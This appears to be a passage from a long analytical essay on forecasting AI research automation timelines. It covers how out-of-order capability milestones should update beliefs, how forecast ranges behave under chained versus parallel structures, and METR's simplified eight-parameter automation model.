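The September 2026 mathematics result is an easier case. For most AGI forecasts, solving the Navier–Stokes problem was at most an indicator. The AIFM contains no gap for it, so solving it early removes no work from the path to SAR.

### How much belief in the chain survives

The AI may have passed a test of research taste only because the test was too easy, and its taste may still fall short of the best scientists'. The forecaster therefore has to ask how likely this result was if the expected order is real, and how likely if there is no fixed order.

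Suppose the forecaster was 80% confident in a strict chain. If the chain is real, an inversion can appear only through mismeasurement, with a 5% chance. If the two abilities develop independently and were equally likely to come first, the chance is 50%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives

$$P(\text{chain}\mid\text{inversion}) = \frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.5}\approx 0.29$$

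One observation has taken belief in the chain from 80% to 29%. The result depends on how reliable the measurements are and on how far apart the forecaster expected the two abilities to be. In the example, coding was due two years before taste. If the interval between them has a standard deviation of two years, taste would come first only 16% of the time even without a chain. Counting mismeasurement in both cases, belief falls as follows:

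| Chance that mismeasurement reverses the order | Abilities expected at the same time | Coding expected two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 19% |
| 5% | 29% | 51% |
| 20% | 62% | 73% |

The bottom row is realistic for vague milestones. There could easily be a 20% risk of misjudging whether AI has reached a milestone like "research taste of a top scientist", and an apparent inversion would then leave the chain more likely to be true than false. The top row suits mathematics better because a proof is much easier to judge.

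Milestones that arrive in order restore confidence in the chain slowly. Each one is 95% likely if the chain holds and 50% likely if the milestones are independent, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the chain by 1.9. Raising the chain's probability from 29% back above 80% takes four such milestones. Milestones whose order is fixed by definition don't count, because they would arrive in that order either way.

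Most forecasters probably believe in a usual order with exceptions, rather than a strict chain or complete independence. Suppose a forecaster assigns 40% to a strict chain, 40% to a usual order that fails a fifth of the time, and 20% to independence. After one inversion, these probabilities become 10%, 40% and 50%. The strict chain has lost most of its support, but the usual order is as likely as before. This forecaster can still expect coding to help with taste, but should stop treating taste as impossible without coding.

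Forecasters need to allow for measurement error, because otherwise a single misjudged test would force them to abandon their expected order of capabilities. In *Markov models for accumulating mutations* (Beerenwinkel and Sullivant, 2007), a strict order of mutations has zero likelihood if even one case contradicts it. Since real data contain errors, Beerenwinkel and Sullivant let a share of the cases break the order and chose the share that fitted best.

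### The date of the missing rung

Taste's early arrival is also evidence about coding. The two abilities share causes, including computing power and general improvements in training, so good news about one is usually good news about the other. If both dates follow bell curves, with means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the new expected date for coding is

$$E[T_{\text{coding}}\mid T_{\text{taste}}=t] = \mu_{\text{coding}} + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{coding}}}{\sigma_{\text{taste}}}\,(t-\mu_{\text{taste}})$$

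If the forecast dates for taste and coding are equally uncertain and have a correlation of 0.5, taste arriving two years early moves coding's date one year earlier, from year 4 to year 3. If coding's date were twice as uncertain as taste's, the same correlation would move it the full two years. If the two dates were uncorrelated, coding's date wouldn't move.

A chained forecast, which dates the second milestone by adding a gap to the first one's date, implies a different adjustment. If the gap is unrelated to the first date, the second milestone moves a year earlier for each year the first does. If the gaps tend to be short together, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed for the AI 2027 gaps, the second moves by more than a year. It can move by only half a year, as in the formula with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, if an early first milestone tends to be followed by a longer gap.

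How far to move the later dates depends on why a milestone arrived early. A better general training method should bring all of them forward, but a trick that works only on coding should leave the date of good research taste roughly where it was. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a 25% chance that AI will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. It then allows probably well over a year to automate research engineering, and another 3 to 18 months for the rest of AI research. Reaching the month-long tasks early would shorten the next gap. But if research engineering were automated quickly because it was surprisingly easy, the gap after it should be longer, since that would be little evidence that the rest is easy too.

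The formula gives year 3 for coding, but it is already year 4 and coding hasn't arrived. So the forecaster has to rule out every date that has passed and average over the rest. If both original dates had a standard deviation of two years, the remaining uncertainty about coding is $2\sqrt{1-0.5^2}\approx1.73$ years, and the new average is about year 5.1.

| What the forecaster knows in year 4 | Expected date for coding |
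|---|---|
| Nothing new (the original forecast) | Year 4.0 |
| Taste has arrived, ignoring whether coding has | Year 3.0 |
| Coding has not arrived, ignoring taste | Year 5.6 |
| Taste has arrived and coding has not | Year 5.1 |

After taste, the higher rung, arrives two years early, the expected date for coding, the lower rung, is a year later than in the original forecast. It is later because coding has not yet arrived, but it is still half a year earlier than it would be if taste had not arrived either.

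A stronger correlation would give an earlier date, about year 4.3 for a correlation of 0.9. But at that correlation, there was only a 2% chance that coding would still be missing when taste arrived in year 4. The fact that it was missing is a reason to think the two abilities are less closely related.

Real forecasts are lopsided, so it is usually better to apply the formula to the logarithms of the waiting times. Taste took two-thirds of its expected time. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal spreads on the logarithmic scale, coding's expected wait is multiplied by the square root of two-thirds, which reduces it from 4 years to about 3.3, before accounting for the fact that coding hasn't arrived yet. The shape of the distribution also determines how the expected remaining wait changes while an overdue capability stays missing. It keeps shrinking with a bell curve, stays the same with the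 constant-chance model used for mutations, and can grow with a lognormal.

The endpoint can now be dated. If the chain is real after all, taste hasn't truly arrived. Coding is due in year 5.6, taste two years later and the endpoint three years after that, in year 10.6. If there is no chain, the endpoint comes three years after coding, in year 8.1, or in year 7 if coding was only an indicator. Weighting these dates by the remaining belief in the chain gives the following averages:

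| | 29% belief in the chain | 51% belief in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Otherwise, coding is needed for the last stretch | Year 8.8 | Year 9.4 |
| Otherwise, coding was only an indicator | Year 8.0 | Year 8.8 |

Taste has arrived two years early, but the endpoint, originally forecast for year 9, moves to somewhere between one year earlier and a few months later. Moving the whole schedule two years earlier would give year 7, which is right only if the chain is certainly false and coding certainly doesn't matter.

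### Replacing the ladder with a network

A ladder puts every milestone in a single line, but some abilities may depend on others while the rest develop side by side. Mathematicians call this arrangement a partial order. Engineers have planned projects this way since the late 1950s, using the critical path method. They list every task, how long it takes and which tasks must finish before it can start. The longest route through the resulting network sets the finishing date. Tasks off that route have slack, so finishing them early doesn't bring the date forward.

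PERT, a related method developed for the US Navy, also allows for uncertain durations. Planners can then simulate the project many times and count how often each task falls on the longest route. In the example, if the last stretch needs both abilities and neither depends on the other, taste arrives after coding, and so delays the endpoint, in 84% of the simulated futures. Once taste arrives in year 4, the last stretch has to wait only for coding. Taste's early arrival saved two years on its own route, but the last stretch can start only about a year sooner than planned, in year 5.1 instead of year 6.

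To use these methods, a planner has to know which tasks depend on which. Builders know that walls need foundations because people have built many houses. Nobody has built AGI, so a planner using these methods for AI would be guessing at the dependencies as well as the durations.

Biologists faced a similar problem with cancer, in which mutations pile up in a partly fixed order. Conjunctive Bayesian networks are a way to infer that order from data. An event can't happen until all of its parents, the events that must come before it, have happened. *Conjunctive Bayesian networks* gives a drug-resistance example in which changes at positions 20 and 82 of a protein must come before a change at position 54. In the version with dates, the clock for event $j$ starts when the last of its parents arrives:

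$$T_j = \max_{i\in\text{parents}(j)} T_i + Z_j$$

Here $Z_j$ is a random wait with a constant chance of ending at any moment. Gerstung and Beerenwinkel show that every additional order constraint lengthens the expected wait if the rates stay the same. Take three abilities with waits that average one year:

| Order | Expected time until all three arrive |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 3 years |
| A and B in either order, then C | 2.5 years |
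| No constraints | 1.8 years |

A forecaster who disproves a chain has to re-estimate the rates as well as remove the arrows between abilities. Removing the arrows but keeping the old gaps could bring the endpoint forward by more than a year, and the resulting date would be too early. Suppose A arrived after one year and B a year later. If B depended on A, it took one year, because its clock started when A arrived. Removing the arrow lets the two develop side by side, but it also means that B took two years and was slower than the forecaster thought.

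These networks also need many cases. Beerenwinkel and Sullivant fitted them to between 7 and 12 genetic events at a time:

| Data | Events | Cases | Best-fitting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drug resistance | 7 | 364 | Two separate pathways, consistent with 87% of the cases |
| Prostate cancer | 9 | 54 | A few links, consistent with 89%, with no order at all as the runner-up |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 42 | Three links, consistent with 93% |
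| Colon cancer | 12 | 35 | No order at all |

The colon cancer result is sobering because biologists have good reasons to expect an order there. Gerstung and Beerenwinkel explain that damage to a gene called *APC* must stop cells from self-destructing before certain other mutations can spread. Both *APC* and *KRAS*, one of those later mutations, were among the 12 genes, but the method still found no order with data from 35 tumors.

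AI has only one history, but its milestones have dates, which is an advantage over cancer research, where each tumor is usually observed only once. *Identifying restrictions in the order of accumulation of mutations during tumor progression* notes that data following cases over time would be better for inferring order but are much harder to get. Still, a single dated history is very weak evidence about rates. If one gap between milestones lasted a year, and such gaps have a constant chance of ending per unit of time, a 95% confidence interval for their average length runs from about three months to 40 years.

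Researchers could treat each AI model as a separate case and record which tasks it can do. With dozens of cases, they might find an order among narrow skills. But companies copy each other's methods, train on much of the same data and build new models from old ones. If thirty models all learned to code before they learned to plan experiments, that might reflect one training decision that everyone copied. And no model has reached the highest capability levels, so researchers can't use these data to learn what comes before them.

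Two refinements from cancer research carry over better. The hidden conjunctive Bayesian network in *The Temporal Order of Genetic and Pathway Alterations in Tumorigenesis* allows for errors in observing each event, such as detecting a mutation that has no effect. A benchmark score that doesn't reflect performance on real work is a similar error. *Cancer Evolution*, a review, reports stronger evidence of order among signaling pathways, each involving several genes, than among individual genes. If AI is similar, a forecaster might do better to order broad abilities than particular tests, although broad abilities have vaguer thresholds.

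### The case for a small update

Someone who sees one inversion has usually looked at many milestones. Ten milestones form 45 pairs. If mismeasurement has a 5% chance of reversing each pair, a real chain would still produce about two apparent inversions on average. The fall from 80% to 29% is justified only if the forecaster picked the pair in advance or has accounted for all the pairs that appeared in the expected order. Mismeasurement is less likely to reverse milestones that are far apart, but people notice and write about the exceptions.

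The thresholds are also loose enough to cause inversions on their own. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with companies' data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. A sequence of milestones that used benchmarks for one and company data for the next could easily show the wrong order. Lifland and colleagues admit it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

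These objections have little force against the Navier–Stokes result, which had a clear threshold. The update there is small because few people relied on the order in question, and the survey respondents had only given dates that implied it.

### The case for a large update

If something happens that a model ruled out, changing the model's settings won't help. For example, the AIFM fixes the order of SAR and TED-AI, so if AI automated the rest of office work before AI research, the forecasters would need a different model.

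A milder version of this problem arose in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report. Even Kokotajlo's version of the AIFM, the most aggressive of the group's forecasts, had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. If someone had been 80% confident in that version and 20% confident in an alternative that gave such a speed-up a 30% chance, Bayes' rule would cut their confidence in Kokotajlo's version to about 35%.

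Lifland and colleagues first kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the remaining futures, the median date for SAR was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth between the two points was slower than in most of the futures that matched November alone. This kind of filtering can identify which settings fit the evidence if the model is right, but it can't test the model itself. A forecast that rests on a few percent of the simulations also depends on a part of the model that nobody had much reason to check. They recognized this and looked for reasons the model had been wrong. METR's estimate was also imprecise. Its researchers would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and they attributed only about 80% of the acceleration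 to AI.

A surprise can also change several parts of a forecast at once. Redwood Research had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks and on METR's tasks to differ about fourfold, but they differed roughly 20-fold. It concluded that AI was further along than it had thought and was useful at a lower level of capability. For both reasons, it also expected faster progress that year. Treating these three changes as separate evidence would count some of it twice, but ignoring how the first two affect expected progress would make the update too small.

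*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) avoids both mistakes by separately revising three links in the feedback loop of AI research. Better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson concluded that the first link was much stronger than expected. The estimate for the second changed only a little, because a twofold speed-up rules out the most severe shortage of computing power for experiments but leaves room for a shortage later. The estimate for the third rose somewhat, because some recent progress seemed to come from research getting easier. In a revised version six days later, Davidson added that either better coding or better research ability could explain the speed-up. This leaves open which date should move more in a forecast with separate coder and researcher milestones.

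Lifland and colleagues moved their remaining dates a long way. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and by November all of them thought it likely to arrive during 2027. The speed-up in research was a far smaller surprise than a mathematical proof 28 years ahead of schedule, but the pace of research affects every remaining gap.

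## What a broken order does to the stated range of dates

When milestones arrive out of order, how wide the range of dates should be depends on how the milestones relate to one another. Forecasters often keep the central date and widen the range around it. That is sometimes right, but a forecaster who stops believing in a fixed order may need a narrower range.

A hypothetical endpoint requires three abilities. The wait for each has a mean and standard deviation of 2 years and, as in the cancer models, a constant chance of ending at any moment.

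### Sums, longest waits and mixtures

In a chain, each wait starts when the one before it ends, so the means add up to 6 years. If the gaps are independent, a long one is often offset by a short one, and the standard deviation of the total is only

$$\sqrt{2^2+2^2+2^2}\approx 3.5\ \text{years}$$

If the gaps have a correlation of 0.5, they offset each other less and the standard deviation rises to 4.9 years. The correlation would be 0.5 if, for example, all three gaps had the same length half the time and were unrelated the other half.

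If the abilities instead develop side by side from today, the endpoint arrives when the slowest one does. The time until then has a mean of 3.7 years and a standard deviation of 2.3 years.

| Structure | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, independent gaps | 6.0 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 2.2–10.6 |
| Chain, correlation 0.5 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.2–11.9 |
| Side by side, all three needed | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.2–6.7 |
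| Even mixture of the independent chain and side by side | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 1.5–9.1 |

The last row is for a forecaster who can't decide between a chain and no order at all. If structure A has weight $w$ and structure B has the rest, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

$$\sigma^2 = w\sigma_A^2 + (1-w)\sigma_B^2 + w(1-w)(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2$$

The first two terms average the variances of the two structures. The third adds variance that grows with the distance between their means and, for a given distance, is largest when the forecaster considers the two structures equally likely.

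Someone who started with the independent chain and now gives even odds to it and the side-by-side forecast should move the mean date more than a year earlier and narrow the standard deviation from 3.5 years to 3.2. Someone who started with the side-by-side forecast and reached the same even odds should move the mean date later and widen the standard deviation from 2.3 years to 3.2. For someone who started with the chain with correlated gaps, an even split with the side-by-side forecast narrows the standard deviation from 4.9 years to 4.0.

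The narrowing depends on keeping the 2-year waits, which may not be justified once a forecaster drops the order. If the forecaster has separate reasons to expect the endpoint in year 6, three abilities developing in parallel must take 3.3 years each on average. The standard deviation is then 3.8 years, slightly larger than the independent chain's.

### When a surprise narrows the range

Suppose a forecaster holds the even mixture in year 0 and checks again in year 2, with no doubt about which abilities have arrived.

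| What has arrived by year 2 | Belief in the chain | Mean further wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 5.7 years | 3.4 years |
| Only the first ability on the list | 81% | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Only an ability from later in the list | 0% | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The range is narrowest after the inversion (bottom row) because it rules out the chain, which had the later and more uncertain date. The range is widest after two years in which nothing arrives, because that shifts belief toward the chain. The chance of two such years is 37% in the chain and 5% if the abilities develop side by side.

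But if the forecaster doubts that the ability has really arrived and still gives the chain a 29% probability, the further wait averages 3.9 years with a standard deviation of 3.0, a wider range than if the first ability had arrived when expected. So the advice to widen the range suits vague milestones such as "top research taste" better than ones that are easy to judge.

After the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model (AIFM) came out, a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce uncertainty about when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. The AI Futures Project answered that "in expectation it should go down or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily go up, particularly if timelines turned out to be longer. More of the probability would then fall in the long right tail, where computing power and staff grow more slowly and each step of progress takes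 more years. A single piece of new evidence can increase any consistent forecaster's variance, but new evidence can't increase it on average.

### The inversion chance hidden in two dates

Two published dates with ranges already imply something about how likely their order is to break. If milestone A is due before milestone B, both dates follow bell curves and their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{B first}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu_B-\mu_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

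where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below $x$. For dates one year apart, each with a standard deviation of 2 years:

| How the dates are related | Chance that B comes first |
|---|---|
| No correlation | 36% |
| Correlation 0.5 | 31% |
| Correlation 0.9 | 13% |
| A chain, whose gaps can't be negative | 0% |

A forecaster who puts the chance of an inversion at about 10% must therefore accept a correlation of roughly 0.92. That is high for two abilities that people can train separately, and few forecasters would give that figure if asked directly.

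Equal ranges are also suspicious in a chained forecast, because the second date is the first date plus a gap, so its range should normally be wider. Suppose the gap averages one year and both dates have a standard deviation of 2 years. If the gap is independent of the first date, it must be exactly one year in every future. If the gap varies, it must tend to be shorter when the first milestone comes late. That can happen, for example when coding is the last skill to arrive, but the forecaster should state that assumption.

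Readers can make the opposite mistake by treating linked dates as independent. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 and AC a 10% chance of arriving after April 2030. Drawing the two dates independently would put SAR before 2029 and AC after April 2030 in 5% of futures, an order that the definitions make impossible.

The AIFM's zero chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) arriving before SAR is more questionable because it comes from the equations rather than the definitions. Lifland and colleagues describe how Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, adjusted the simulated TED-AI dates for influences the model leaves out. To allow for faster chip production, Halstead randomly capped the time from AC to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability for each of the four options. To allow for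 unknown bottlenecks, Halstead added a 25% chance that this time would have a six-month minimum. Both adjustments change the spread of the gap, but neither lets TED-AI arrive before AC.

Halstead did judge that taste and coding are correlated. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead took this as a reason to expect AC sooner, because human-level taste being closer than expected suggests that human-level coding is closer too. That inference is sensible, but a number for the correlation would let readers work out how likely Halstead thought it was that full taste would come first.

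### Three forecasters, one model

In August 2026, three forecasters at the AI Futures Project published ranges for AC based on the same model with different settings and adjustments.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
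| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 10th percentiles are five months apart, and their medians differ by a little over two years, but their 90th percentiles differ by 40 years. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile is about three times as far away as his median, while Lifland's is about 13 times as far away as his.

These ranges assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group's earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but Lifland and colleagues admit that in practice some of them had assumed there would be none. A reader who expects governments to intervene should put more probability on late dates than any of the three did, regardless of the order in which the milestones arrive.

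Long tails like Halstead's and Lifland's can come from very few assumptions. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simplified timelines model, found that one of the AIFM's 33 parameters could move AC from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The 21-year difference is almost as wide as Halstead's 80% interval, though Kwa was testing the earlier version of the model, which relied on time horizons alone.

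Kwa thought that time horizon was too poorly defined to settle this parameter and that estimates of uplift would give much narrower ranges. The August version puts most weight on uplift, which makes the shape of the time-horizon trend less important. But estimates of coding uplift at the time ran from METR's 1.04 to the Anthropic staff's 4, so it isn't obvious that the ranges should become much narrower.

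Reporting only a median and an interval can hide a disagreement like this one. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a trend that puts AC in 2028 and another that puts it in 2049, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. The combined forecast has a mean of mid-2038 and a standard deviation of nearly 11 years. Yet AC arrives near 2038 in almost none of the simulated futures, and a reader who sees only these summary figures can't tell that the date depends on the shape of the trend.

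### Doubt about the model itself

Drawing a simulation's settings at random accounts for uncertainty about their values, such as how fast coding uplift is growing, but not for uncertainty about whether the model's equations are right or whether TED-AI has to follow SAR.

Even within one model, the range of dates depends on whether the inputs vary together. Kwa's simplified model has eight parameters and draws its inputs independently. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, AI research reaches 99% automation after 2036 only if software improvements quickly get harder and better AI is also slow to take over more of the work. If each has a 10% chance of happening, both happen 1% of the time when the draws are independent, but 10% of the time if the same obstacle causes both. Drawing the inputs independently therefore makes late dates unlikely in the forecast, even if no one judged them to be.

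Forecasters have to adjust a model's results by judgment to account for uncertainty about the model itself. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave AC a median date of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Lifland had also pushed back the AI 2027 model's date for the superhuman coder, and by December thought the later date looked more accurate.

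Doubts about a model can also move parts of a forecast earlier. Lifland raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of AC from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

In August 2026, Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered the chance of AC arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Halstead didn't describe this as a mixture, but the same numbers result from giving 80% weight to the model and 20% to an alternative under which AC has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. Writing the adjustment as a mixture would force a forecaster to describe the alternative.

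Kokotajlo, by contrast, became slightly more confident, because the three methods of estimating when AC will arrive gave nearly the same date. Comparing the pace of events with AI 2027 also gave a similar date, mid-2027 if events move at 75% of the scenario's speed or early 2028 if they move at 60%.

Averaging several methods should narrow the range less when their errors are correlated. The average of three independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 2 years, has a standard deviation of about 1.2 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, that figure is about 1.9 years. Lifland and colleagues concede that they might have been subconsciously biased toward inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

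The speed-up that METR reported in November was larger than in almost all the simulated futures, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Lifland and Halstead had allowed for errors in the model mostly by adding probability to late AC dates, which doesn't account for progress that is faster than the model predicts.

Tadepalli questioned whether faster AI research shortens the step from SAR to TED-AI, and no random draw of settings would capture that doubt. Someone who shares it should give some weight to a separate model structure in which the arrival of TED-AI depends on something else, rather than add a few years to every date.

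### The multiple-stage fallacy and its opposite

Breaking a forecast into stages can distort the range. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against listing the stages an event must pass through, giving each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities into a very small number. His main example was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination by naming six stages and giving him about a 50% chance at each. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets put his chance of passing the other two at about 75%, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures.

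Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People forget that the probability of each stage should assume success at all the earlier ones, and even those who remember find it hard to imagine how much that success would change their minds. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes almost anything look unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Trump won enough delegates at the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place, so in effect he skipped a stage.

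The first mistake can be large in an AI forecast. In the chain with correlated gaps, each gap has a 39% chance of lasting less than a year. Multiplying the three 39% chances together gives a 6% chance that all three gaps will be that short. But after one short gap, the chance that the next is also short rises to 70%, and after two it rises to 83%, so the correct chance is 23%. A forecaster who uses 39% for every gap because 83% seems too high for an unfamiliar technology will underestimate the chance of rapid progress nearly fourfold.

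Yudkowsky concluded that people shouldn't reason this way at all. Another of his examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had estimated the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones succeeded. He also argued that listing the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go too smoothly. Businesses use the same method to predict how many visitors will become customers, and Kaufman thought it worked much better than guessing the total.

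Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine having already been surprised several times, and called this a real drawback. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of cryonics. If it had passed most of its stages, the most likely explanation might be that it had become big and successful, which would make it more likely to pass nearly all the rest. Another commenter objected that the name lets people dismiss any argument with stages without showing what is wrong with it. I think this is fair.

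The multiplication rule is correct, and the errors come from the numbers people put into it or from requiring stages that the event could skip.

Chained forecasts usually add durations instead of multiplying probabilities, so a longer list of steps distorts them differently. If a forecaster splits each 2-year gap in the example into two independent 1-year gaps, each with a standard deviation of 1 year, the mean is still 6 years, but the standard deviation falls from 3.5 to 2.4 years even though nobody has learned anything about AI. Keeping the original range would require a correlation of 0.2 between each pair of the six gaps. If the forecaster is reluctant to give any named step less than 2 years, the same split doubles the mean to 12 years.

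The opposite error is to ignore how conditions multiply. When three abilities develop side by side in the example, each has an 80% chance of arriving by year 3.2. If the abilities are independent, the chance that all three have arrived by then is only 51%, so giving the endpoint the same 80% chance would be too optimistic. But AI abilities share causes, so treating them as independent exaggerates the difficulty. The chance of having all three would be 80% if they were perfectly correlated, though it could be as low as 40% if they compete for the same staff and chips.

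### What to publish

A forecaster whose endpoint depends on a sequence should publish at least three things besides a median and a range: dates that depend on which milestones have arrived, the chance that each pair arrives out of order, and the weight given to each structure. For the even mixture, with three abilities and an endpoint in about four years, they would look like this:

| Published item | Value |
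|---|---|
| Weight on each structure | Chain 50%, side by side 50% |
| Endpoint if the chain is real | Year 5.3 (80% interval 2.2–10.6) |
| Endpoint if the abilities develop side by side | Year 3.2 (80% interval 1.2–6.7) |
| Chance that any given pair arrives out of order | 25% |
| Chance of at least one inversion | 42% |
| Mean endpoint date if nothing has arrived by year 2 | Year 7.7 |
| Mean endpoint date if only the first ability has arrived by then | Year 5.8 |
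| Mean endpoint date if only a later one has | Year 5.0 |

Forecasters have started to ask conditional questions. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Asking the same question twice, once with coding fully automated and once without, would show how much the respondents think the order matters.

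Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to include conditional questions about policy, such as how a timeline would change under different investments or diplomatic agreements. They recommend that independent groups stress-test influential models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with events. If forecasts stated the chance that capabilities arrive out of order, those comparisons could begin much sooner, because people can check the order in which coding and research taste arrived years before they can score a date for the endpoint.

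## Forecasting the endpoint without the milestones in between

A forecaster who doesn't trust the order of the milestones can try to forecast the endpoint without them. The forecaster picks one quantity that rises steadily, such as the share of AI research that AI can do, and extrapolates it to the level that defines the endpoint, rather than predicting when an AI coder and then an AI researcher will arrive.

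### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa built METR's simplified timelines model of February 2026 this way. It tracks $f$, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. Effective compute, the product of computation $C$ and software efficiency $S$, determines that share:

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{C\,S}{E_{50}}\right)^{v}$$

Here $E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly further progress turns into automation. Software improves at the rate

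$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta}\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}$$

where $L$ is the human staff. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so they crowd into fewer tasks as $f$ rises, and each of those tasks gets more labor. Better software raises $f$, and a higher $f$ speeds up the work on software. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labor and computation, and $\beta$ sets how fast improvements get harder to find.

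| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold per year |
| Slowness of automation, $1/v$ | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labor's share of the returns, $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$ | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, $\alpha+\zeta$ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, $\beta$ | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human staff | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
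| Computation | Grows 2.6-fold yearly until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa calls these inputs "basically educated guesses". A short calculation shows how they produce a date. If AI could do a fraction $f$ = 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, the odds $f/(1-f)$ were 0.6. At 99% automation the odds are 99, or 165 times as high. With $1/v$ at 2.85, the middle of its range, effective compute must grow by a factor of $165^{2.85}$, or about 2 million. It was growing 13-fold per year (5 × 2.6), so at a constant rate it would reach that level in 5.7 years, in September 2031. Kwa's simulations, in which the rates change over time, give a median date during 2032. In most of them, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold.

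Even without intermediate milestones, the forecast still depends on how the forecaster defines the endpoint. At the same constant rate, AI reaches 90% automation in January 2029, 99% in September 2031 and 99.9% in March 2034.

Kwa reports two disagreements about the inputs. David Rein preferred a range of 2.1 to 4.2 for $1/v$, which moves the earliest date for 99% automation in the constant-rate calculation from the end of 2028 to early 2030. In Kwa's equations, unlimited computation with a fixed staff produces unlimited progress, which Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thought implausible. Kwa found it less implausible than Lifland did, and pointed out that the ratio of labor to computation changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, so this assumption hardly affects the dates.

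A more serious weakness is that nobody can test the model against past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and put little weight on the exact date, but concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

### The order inside a smooth curve

Kwa's model has no coder milestone, but it still assumes that AI takes over tasks in a fixed order, from easy to hard. AI can do each task once effective compute reaches a certain level, and the S-shaped curve for $f$ adds up the tasks whose level has been reached. The forecaster doesn't have to name the tasks, but does have to assume that the ones AI has already taken over are a fair guide to how fast the rest will follow.

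That assumption fails if AI takes over one kind of work much faster than another. Suppose half of research consists of tasks with easily checked results, and half of tasks where success is hard to judge. In January 2026, AI can do 60% of the first half and 15% of the second, or 37.5% overall. Effective compute grows 13-fold per year, and automation proceeds at the fast end of Kwa's range ($1/v = 1.5$) for the easily checked tasks and at the slow end (4.2) for the others. A year later, AI can do 57% of all tasks. A forecaster who fits a single curve to those two totals expects 99% automation in mid-2032. It arrives in early 2035 instead, because most of the first year's gains came from easily checked tasks, and few of those were left to automate.

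Measuring automation as a share of work also treats all work that takes the same time as equally valuable. In Kwa's model, automating a tenth of the work saves the same labor whether that tenth is choosing experiments or cleaning data. But better choices of experiments would make every experiment more valuable, which is why the AIFM has a separate multiplier for research taste. For this reason, Kwa offered the model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, not of how fast progress goes afterwards.

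### METR's assessment of Anthropic

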